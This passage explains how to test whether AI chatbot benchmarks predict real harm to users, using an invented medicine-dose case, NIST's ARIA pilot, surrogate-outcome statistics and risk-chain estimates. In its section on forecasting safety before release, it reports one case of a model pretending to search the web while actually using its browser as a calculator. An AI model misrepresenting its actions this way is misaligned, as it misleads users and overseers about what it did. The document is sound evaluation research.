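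To protect users' privacy, the company gives the university only totals and reworded examples, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Transluce. The search may have missed some conversations, such as one where a user asked "can I double up tonight?" without naming a medicine.

The university then interviews 24 people who have asked a chatbot about their tablets, six for each situation. Several also take a diuretic, which lowers blood pressure by making the body pass more water. They call it their water tablet, don't think of it as a blood-pressure medicine, and didn't mention it to the chatbot. The university could not have learned this from the chat records, which contain only what people typed.

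Interviews with 24 people cannot show how common the misunderstanding is, because the sample is small and the researchers chose it deliberately instead of at random. The interviews are meant to find problems that later steps can count, though they may miss some. If one user in ten had a particular problem, a random sample of 24 would have a 92% chance of including at least one person who had it. For a problem affecting one user in a hundred, the chance would be only 21%. Deliberate selection can improve those odds if the researchers know which users are more likely to be affected, but they can't interview people who died or were too ill to talk.

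The search and the interviews show the benchmark's designers which four situations to cover, how often each occurs, and that users tend not to mention the water tablet. Pharmacists and researchers write 50 prompts for each situation, worded the way users write and without mentioning the tablet. A reply passes if it warns that changing the dose may be unsafe for someone who takes another blood-pressure medicine.

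One model, Model B, fails 4% of the prompts about missed tablets, 16% of those about side effects, 8% of those about low supplies and 42% of those about feeling well. The plain average of these rates is 17.5%, but the average weighted by how often people ask each kind of question is 12%. The team also reports the four rates, because a rare question may be the most dangerous one.

The team screens 20 models in a day with the benchmark. Model A does best, failing 3% of prompts. The team chooses A and B for a trial, since testing all 20 with 600 people each would take 12,000 participants. Screening makes the trial practical, but if the benchmark is wrong, the team may eliminate the model that would have served people best. Including a model from the middle of the ranking in the trial gives the team some chance of noticing the error.

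For the trial, the team recruits 1,800 adults who take blood-pressure tablets. It randomly assigns 600 to Model A, 600 to Model B and 600 to whatever sources they would normally use. Everyone reads about a patient who has become dizzy and also takes a water tablet, then decides what the patient should take the next day. Pharmacists agree beforehand which doses are unsafe. Nobody changes their own treatment, and a pharmacist explains the right answer at the end.

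Ninety people using Model A (15%) choose an unsafe dose, compared with 54 using Model B (9%) and 60 using their normal sources (10%). The rate is 6 percentage points lower with Model B than with Model A (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 9.7), although Model B did worse on the benchmark.

### Resolving a disagreement

The team switches to an explanatory sequence. It gives the transcripts to pharmacists, then interviews ten of Model A's users who chose an unsafe dose and ten who chose a safe one. It combines the results in the joint display.

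| Question | Numbers | Transcripts and interviews | Combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do users leave out? | 360 of Model A's 600 users never mentioned the water tablet | Interviewees did not count it as a blood-pressure medicine | Expansion: the interviews explain the omission |
| Does Model A give accurate advice? | It failed 3% of benchmark prompts, compared with 12% for Model B | Pharmacists judged most of its replies accurate | Confirmation |
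| Do people use its advice safely? | 15% chose an unsafe dose, compared with 9% for Model B | Users described it as careful and reassuring | Disagreement: users felt safer than they were |

The transcripts may explain the last row. Model A often told people that they could change the dose if they took no other blood-pressure medicine. This advice was accurate and passed the benchmark. But people who did not count their water tablet as a blood-pressure medicine thought they met the condition, and the warning made the advice sound more trustworthy.

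To check this, the team also has to read the conversations in which people chose a safe dose. Model A gave such conditional advice to 63 of the 90 people who chose an unsafe dose and to 153 of the 510 who chose a safe one. This means 29% of the people who received conditional advice chose an unsafe dose, compared with 7% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how they phrased their questions, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

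The team tests the explanation on 1,200 new participants. Half use Model A as before, and half use a version that asks about other tablets, "including water tablets", before it suggests any change. In the first group, 84 people (14%) make unsafe choices, compared with 48 (8%) in the second, a difference of 6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.5). The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove that this was the only difference between Models A and B.

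The marking rule was also wrong. Many of Model B's "failures" were short replies that told people to keep to the prescribed dose and call a pharmacist. These replies didn't mention other medicines, but they led to safe decisions. The new rule passes a model if it asks about other medicines before suggesting a change, or advises against any change until a pharmacist agrees. The revised benchmark will need its own numerical test before anyone relies on it to predict harm.

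With so many kinds of evidence, researchers could easily favour whichever one suits them. The company could have advertised the 3% failure rate and the satisfied users and left out the trial. The best protection is to write down beforehand which evidence will be used to answer each question. Here, the team should use the trial to judge whether people choose safer doses, and use the interviews to explain that result but not to override it. The people who classify the transcripts should also not know what each user decided, and the team should publish every row of the display.

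Even under these rules, someone still has to choose the outcomes and decide what counts as conditional advice. Quantitative analysis also requires judgement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. The team also could not have planned for an explanation it had not yet thought of, so it needed a new experiment after the interviews.

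### When the model has already changed

By the time the team finishes, the company may have replaced Model A. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same model version throughout a trial, which makes the result easier to interpret but does not keep it up to date.

The explanation for a trial's result may stay useful for longer than the result itself. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that once experiments with people have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on users, researchers can turn that behaviour into an efficient static test. With such a test, the team could check within hours whether a new model gives conditional advice without first asking about other tablets. The test would not detect a new kind of failure, such as a model that asks so many questions that people give up and guess,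 so each major new model would still need a small trial.

The company then monitors ordinary use to check the forecast. It gives the revised version to a random half of its users first, and asks consenting users who enquired about a dose what they took over the following week. The revision reduced unsafe choices by 43% in the experiment. If 2% of these users were taking an unsafe dose before, and the same proportional reduction applies, the rate should fall to about 1.1%.

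With about 3,300 replies from each half, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. People may not remember or admit what they took, so pharmacy or hospital records would help check their answers. If the fall does not appear, the team goes back to the conversations and interviews, since real patients may be doing something the trial's participants did not. Monitoring can also reveal new situations to add to the benchmark, such as questions about a newly approved drug.

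### ARIA's three kinds of test

Several groups have proposed ways to combine tests of AI systems, but few have published results. The main exception is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe its pilot in a paper of the same name. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which planned meals, planned trips or gave information about television series without spoilers.

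Each application could go through three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators sent it prepared prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a realistic purpose and kept talking to it until they felt they had the information they needed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 US residents enrolled in the red-teaming event in September and October 2024.

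The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. According to the full pilot report from NIST (2025), a spoiler represented private or dangerous information, an unsuitable meal represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and an invented travel route represented confident falsehoods in general. This made it safe to involve the public. But an application that keeps the end of *Friends* secret may not protect medical records, so someone would have to test separately whether results on the stand-ins predict the more serious risks.

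*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications. The scores combine experts' judgments of 196 conversations with ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is unreliable or does not work as intended.

| Test | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
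| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Within the columns, compared with field testing, prepared prompts made two applications look better and the meal planner look much worse, so no single correction would turn these model-testing scores into field scores.

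The TV guide got a higher (worse) score in field testing than in red teaming, partly because the two groups answered different questions. Field testers rated how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was, and those ratings counted towards the score. Red teamers answered questions about other things, such as how many of their attacks had succeeded.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's result. Field testers may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may handle automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have represented ordinary use.

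The detailed scores count against the first explanation. Experts answered the same five questions about the model-testing and field conversations, and their scores averaged 6.30 for model testing and 2.84 for the field, so the gap remains even without the users' opinions. The eight model-testing prompts also look unusual, since all of them concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the high scores came from small samples.

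To help separate the remaining explanations, researchers could automatically send the field testers' own opening messages to the meal planner. If the planner did well, the content of the original prompts was probably the problem, but if it still did badly, the automated format would be a more likely cause.

ARIA combines its results in a measurement tree, in which each number summarises the numbers below it. For the overall score, the pilot took the highest of the three test scores. A fixed rule like this prevents evaluators from hiding the worst result, but it also allowed eight odd prompts to determine the meal planner's overall score of 6.30. Averaging its three scores would have given about 4.2. Readers can still follow the tree down to see how the overall score was produced.

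A joint display would preserve some information that the tree leaves out. NIST's questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, and why. The overall score does not use those answers, though they might show whether people would have noticed an unsafe ingredient before eating it. The pilot had only 19 field testers, so it provides little evidence about rare failures.

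NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme, so a low score is not official approval. According to UMBC (2026), NIST was also seeking comments in August 2026 on TEVV-Athlon, a separate four-stage method that organisations could use to design their own tests.

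### Proposals still waiting for results

The other proposals mostly describe how researchers should work. Ibrahim and colleagues want tests to start from what users are trying to do, measure the effect on those users, and involve people to a degree that balances realism against cost and control. They consider chat records the most realistic source and point to research that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the same users over time. They argue for interactive testing but do not report a new experiment.

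*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no results of its own, proposes a sequence much like the first half of the medicine case. Evaluators and the people affected first agree on the problem and on what would probably happen without the evaluation. Red teaming then looks for failures, and field testing measures how often they occur in regular use. *CIRCLE* (2026) organises similar work into a repeating cycle of six stages, and *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) describes field-testing and red-teaming activities for that cycle.

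The most ambitious plan is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes panels of thousands of people who would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they ignored the system or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks. Participants and a language model would both classify the results using the same written criteria.

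This arrangement could separate the effects of use from the effects of scoring, which are easy to confuse. If the same scorer finds more problems in the panel's conversations than in the scripted ones, the difference probably comes from how people use the system. Any disagreement between a person and a language model over how to classify the same conversation comes from the scoring.

FRAME also addresses the objections about privacy and cost. It would recreate an organisation's work in a test environment and recruit participants, such as nurses or civil servants, instead of reading the organisation's records. One central body would maintain the panels so that each organisation wouldn't have to build its own. But a recreated workplace contains only the pressures somebody thought to describe, and would probably have left out the water tablet. Sponsors would pay for studies and choose questions,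 though Schwartz and Waters say sponsors would have no control over methods, analysis or publication.

For harms too serious to study directly, such as severe emotional dependence, FRAME would use safer tasks meant to involve the same mechanisms. Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that such substitutes mislead if nobody checks them against the real harms. Their paper describes plans and reports no results, so it is too early to say whether the panels would predict harm better than a good benchmark.

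*Principles and Guidelines* covers only the trial part of a mixed-method design and reports no trial of its own, but its 33 guidelines would make trials easier to combine with other evidence. The paper calls for records of the model version, prompts, settings and any departures from the original plan, because outsiders usually can't inspect or rerun a company's model. In the medicine case, a later team would need those records to tell whether a new result came from a different model, a different prompt or a change in what patients do.

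## Testing whether a benchmark score predicts harm

The team in the medicine-dose case could screen 20 models in a day with its benchmark, but needed 1,800 people to test two models in a trial. A benchmark can replace most trials only if models with better scores reliably harm fewer people. Doctors face the same problem when they judge a heart drug by its effect on a heartbeat tracing because counting deaths would take years. The tracing provides a **surrogate outcome**, an easily measured result used in place of the one people care about. Medical statisticians have spent about four decades working out when to trust surrogates, and their methods also apply to benchmark scores.

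### How a promising surrogate failed

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra, irregular heartbeats were more likely to die than other survivors. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The investigators enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. By the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

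*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a drug of this kind to illustrate the **surrogate paradox**, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though people with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes. This can happen when the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. Severe heart damage may cause both irregular beats and heart failure, and suppressing the irregular beats doesn't repair the damage. The paradox can also happen when a treatment does harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. In the medicine-dose case, Model A's careful-sounding conditions passed the benchmark but seem to have led people to unsafe doses.

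Researchers who use language models to simulate participants often check whether the simulated answers resemble real ones, and take a close resemblance as a sign that the simulation can estimate the effect of a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this assumption with a climate-change experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the simulated answers and errors in the estimated effects was only 0.10. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome.

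### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test of a surrogate. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, he wanted any test for a treatment effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. In simplified form, his main condition is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S),

where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know someone's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

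Extra heartbeats did not meet this condition. If they had, the CAST drugs should have reduced deaths, but the drugs increased deaths, so they must have affected survival by another route. For a chatbot, the condition means that two answers with the same score are equally likely to lead to an unsafe dose, whichever model wrote them.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers have to show that the treatment adds no information about the outcome once the surrogate is known, and a small study can easily miss a difference. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that meeting the criteria also does not prove causation, because they ignore common causes of the surrogate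 and the outcome.

A benchmark score describes a model's outputs, but the outcome it is meant to predict happens to a user, so researchers usually don't have both for the same individual. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, therefore recommends a different kind of validation.

### Validation across many trials

Researchers can collect many trials and check whether the treatments that most improve the surrogate also most improve the outcome.

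| | Heart drugs | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What each trial compares | A drug and a placebo | A new model version and the old one |
| Effect on the surrogate | Change in extra heartbeats | Change in the benchmark score |
| Effect on the outcome | Change in deaths | Change in the share of users who take an unsafe dose |

Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can meet Prentice's condition in every trial and still fail this check. For example, the number of warnings in a chatbot's answers might completely determine how users behave within each trial. But if warnings deter people after some updates and falsely reassure them after others, counting warnings won't predict whether the next update will help. Conversely, every update might improve the score and the outcome by the same amount, even though users who happened to get better-scoring answers fared no better than others on the same version.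 A company deciding whether to release an update needs a score that predicts outcomes across trials.

Even a benchmark score strongly linked to harm would settle few release decisions. In a hypothetical customer-support example, Schultzberg assumes that updates' effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in their effects on users. A company willing to accept a 10% risk of error could release 14% of updates and reject 6% based on their scores alone, but it would still need a trial for the other 80%.

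Biased scoring can also reverse the apparent result. In the same paper, a real improvement of 2 percentage points appears as a decline of 0.25 points because the language model that scores the answers is slightly more likely to mark a good answer as bad when it comes from the new version. Scoring more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

A company that stops running trials also stops collecting evidence about whether its benchmark still works. Schultzberg recommends continuing to run trials on a random sample of the updates that pass the benchmark.

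### Ten models are not enough

Suppose researchers test ten models on the medicine-dose benchmark, then run a trial with 600 people for each model. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark failures | 2% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 17% | 21% |
| Unsafe doses chosen | 9% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 13% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 11% | 14% |

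The correlation, *r*, is 0.60. To find its confidence interval, researchers usually convert it to a scale on which sampling errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.69.

The standard error of z is 1/√(10 − 3) = 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.05 to 1.43. This corresponds to a correlation between −0.05 and 0.89, so the benchmark might not predict harm at all, or it might predict it very well. Removing Model 10 would lower the correlation from 0.60 to 0.40. Estimating a correlation of 0.60 to within about 0.1 would take about 160 models.

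The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but several may come from one developer and share much of their training. Ten such models provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

Sampling error in the trials tends to weaken the observed correlation. With 600 people per model, chance accounts for about 40% of the variance in the ten rates of unsafe doses. Correcting for this would raise the estimated correlation to about 0.78 but would not make the estimate more precise.

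Published correlations between benchmarks are often just as uncertain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between two measures of model safety, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports rank correlations between benchmark results for ten models, ranging from −0.57 to 0.98 on measures of positive behaviour. Even the correlation of −0.57, which was for a benchmark of financial advice, could be due to chance, because its 95% interval would extend from about −0.88 to 0.09. Neither study correlated scores with what happened to users.

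A benchmark score could also appear to predict harm under one scoring method and not under another. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts and scoring methods of different safety benchmarks, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one finance model moved across nine positions in a ranking of 13 models.

### What studies have compared so far

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare AI test scores with what happens in real use, and none seems to have correlated safety-benchmark scores with measured harm to users or with incident reports. The medical-advice trial came fairly close. In that trial, exam scores largely failed to predict how well people did with a chatbot, but the patients' illnesses were invented and only three models were tested.

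Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used that trial to estimate how much a better benchmark could have revealed. The models' accuracy at naming conditions fell from 95% with doctors' descriptions to 83% with single messages from patients and 64% in longer conversations. The users' own accuracy was 34%. A benchmark built from real conversations could therefore detect about half of the total drop. The other half depended on what users did with the answers, which researchers can learn only by studying users. Raman and colleagues caution that these numbers come from one case study and may not hold elsewhere.

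OpenAI has tested whether it can predict before release how a model will behave afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the same graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the model's release, in real conversations.

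For prohibited content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts can reveal how a model might fail, but here they were a poor guide to whether those failures would become more common.

The new method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous release. It predicted that the model would pretend to search the web while using its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They measured the model's behaviour, so even a perfect forecast would not show how many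 users were harmed.

Other companies have measured users' responses, but not harm. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared failures in automated tests with customer satisfaction for about ten versions of a support agent at the digital bank Nubank. It reports a strong correlation but no coefficient or confidence interval. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline experiments and found that a language model's ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. The model had rated how informative the headlines were, so a weak link with clicks is not surprising.

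Older prediction systems show that accuracy may not help if institutions don't act on the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

### When the model or its users change

A link found in past trials may not hold for the next model. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that predicts how a change to an AI assistant will affect user engagement. The system's main component is a classifier trained to predict whether a user will return within six hours.

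In one group of experiments, the raw classifier score predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers. A calibrated version, which also accounted for the difference in tier, was right in all 22. The researchers had fixed the calibration before these experiments began. In eight later experiments with 113 comparisons, the raw score predicted the wrong direction in 31 and the calibrated version in none. For models in the same tier, the calibrated version's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

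These results concern engagement, which is a poor measure of safety. A companion chatbot that isolates people might also bring them back more often.

Combining different kinds of updates can create a misleading correlation between score and outcome. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of update in which the score is unrelated to the outcome within each kind. Combining them gives a squared correlation of 0.81, because one kind has both better scores and better outcomes. Similarly, a benchmark that distinguishes old models from new ones may not help in choosing between two new ones.

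Training can also stop a benchmark score from predicting harm. If developers train a model on the benchmark's prompts, its score may improve while its answers to real users stay the same. Harm can increase even when the score doesn't change. A model with a 5% failure rate will hurt more people if its users change from healthy students to patients who take several medicines.

### Combining cheap and costly measurements

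Researchers have two main ways to combine many measurements that are easy to collect with a few that are hard to collect. One is the **surrogate index**, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed for outcomes that take a long time to appear. It combines several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome.

A company might want to know how a companion chatbot affects loneliness after a year, but its trial lasts only four weeks. In a hypothetical earlier study, each extra point of loneliness at four weeks predicted 0.6 points more after a year, and each hour a week spent with friends predicted 0.5 points less. If the chatbot raises loneliness at four weeks by 2 points and reduces time with friends by an hour a week, the predicted increase in loneliness after a year is 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7 points.

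Besides random assignment in the trial, this estimate requires two assumptions:

- The chatbot affects loneliness after a year only through the two early measurements, which is Prentice's condition again.
- The early measurements predict later loneliness in the same way in the earlier study and in the trial.

If the chatbot also disrupted people's sleep, and months later this made them lonelier, the index could miss the effect. Using an AI model to make the prediction doesn't remove the problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that even an accurate model works as a surrogate only if the treatment acts through a mechanism that the model captures.

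**Prediction-powered inference**, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of real outcomes to correct a large number of predictions:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) in the small sample.

In an invented example, a classifier reads conversations with 100,000 users who asked about a dose and predicts that 2.4% took an unsafe one. Pharmacists then follow up 1,000 of these users, chosen at random. The classifier had flagged 25 of the 1,000, but it wrongly flagged five people and missed two, so 22 had taken an unsafe dose. The correction is (22 − 25) ÷ 1,000, or −0.3 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 2.4% to 2.1%.

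The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 2.6%. The 1,000 follow-ups alone would give an estimate of 2.2%, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. The pharmacists would have had to follow up about 3,000 people to match the combined estimate's precision.

This method works even if the classifier is inaccurate. If it had made 18 mistakes in the sample instead of seven, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the combined interval would be only slightly narrower than the one from the follow-ups alone. The sample must represent all 100,000 users, however. If people who ended up in hospital are less likely to reply, the correction will be too low.

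This example estimates how many users took an unsafe dose, not how many did so because of the chatbot. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers could apply the method to both groups in a randomised trial and subtract one estimate from the other.

### From a failure rate to a number of people

A **risk chain** multiplies a failure rate by estimates of how many people encounter the failure and what happens to them. All the figures in this version of the medicine-dose case are invented.

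| Step | Rate | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | – | 100,000,000 |
| Ask about changing a dose | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Get a bad answer | 5% | 5,000 |
| Act on it and come to harm | 2% | 100 |

The last rate is the hardest to measure. A rate of 0.2% would mean 10 cases a week, and 20% would mean 1,000.

The other rates are uncertain too. Suppose 0.05% to 0.2% of users ask about changing a dose, and 2.5% to 10% of those users get a bad answer. Combining the lowest rates gives 2.5 cases a week, and combining the highest gives 4,000. If the company measured the dose-question and bad-answer rates exactly, the estimate could still be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Narrowing the rate of harm after a bad answer to between 1% and 4% would reduce the uncertainty more, to a range of 12.5 to 800. A more precise benchmark would therefore help much less than finding out what happens to people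 after a bad answer.

If researchers traced 1,000 people who had received bad answers and found that 20 had come to harm, the 95% interval for the last rate in the table would be about 1.1% to 2.9%. With the other rates unchanged, that means 57 to 143 cases a week. The researchers would probably need to use past hospital or pharmacy records, with consent. If they contacted people soon after a bad answer, they would have to warn them, and the warnings would prevent some of the harm the researchers were trying to count.

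Published risk chains rely on similar guesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend weighting failure rates by how often people ask each kind of question. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Yu and colleagues weighted these rates by how often such requests appeared in a public collection of chats, and estimated about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hateful or toxic failures per 100,000 queries.

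Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' replies to US teenagers who had attempted suicide. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, 12.5% of replies fell below the standard for a good response. But the total potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, because ChatGPT's estimated audience was much larger. They stress that they estimated possible exposure, not actual injuries.

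A risk chain like the one for medicine doses also leaves out harm that the chatbot prevents. In that example, 95,000 people a week get a good answer. If 0.2% of them would otherwise have come to harm, the chatbot prevents 190 cases a week, while 100 people come to harm after bad answers. Some of those 100 might have taken an unsafe dose even without the chatbot.

Multiplying the rates can also give the wrong total if the same people are more likely both to get a bad answer and to be hurt by it. Suppose the 2% comes from a study of everyone who asks about a dose, not just those who get bad answers. A tenth of the people who ask also take a water tablet, and they are at greater risk at both steps.

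| | People asking per week | Get a bad answer | Would be harmed by a bad answer | Cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a water tablet | 10,000 | 23% | 11% | 253 |
| Do not take one | 90,000 | 3% | 1% | 27 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 5% | 2% | 280 |

The average rates are still 5% and 2%, but there are 280 cases a week instead of 100. To avoid this error, researchers need to measure the last rate among people who received bad answers, or calculate the chain separately for each group.
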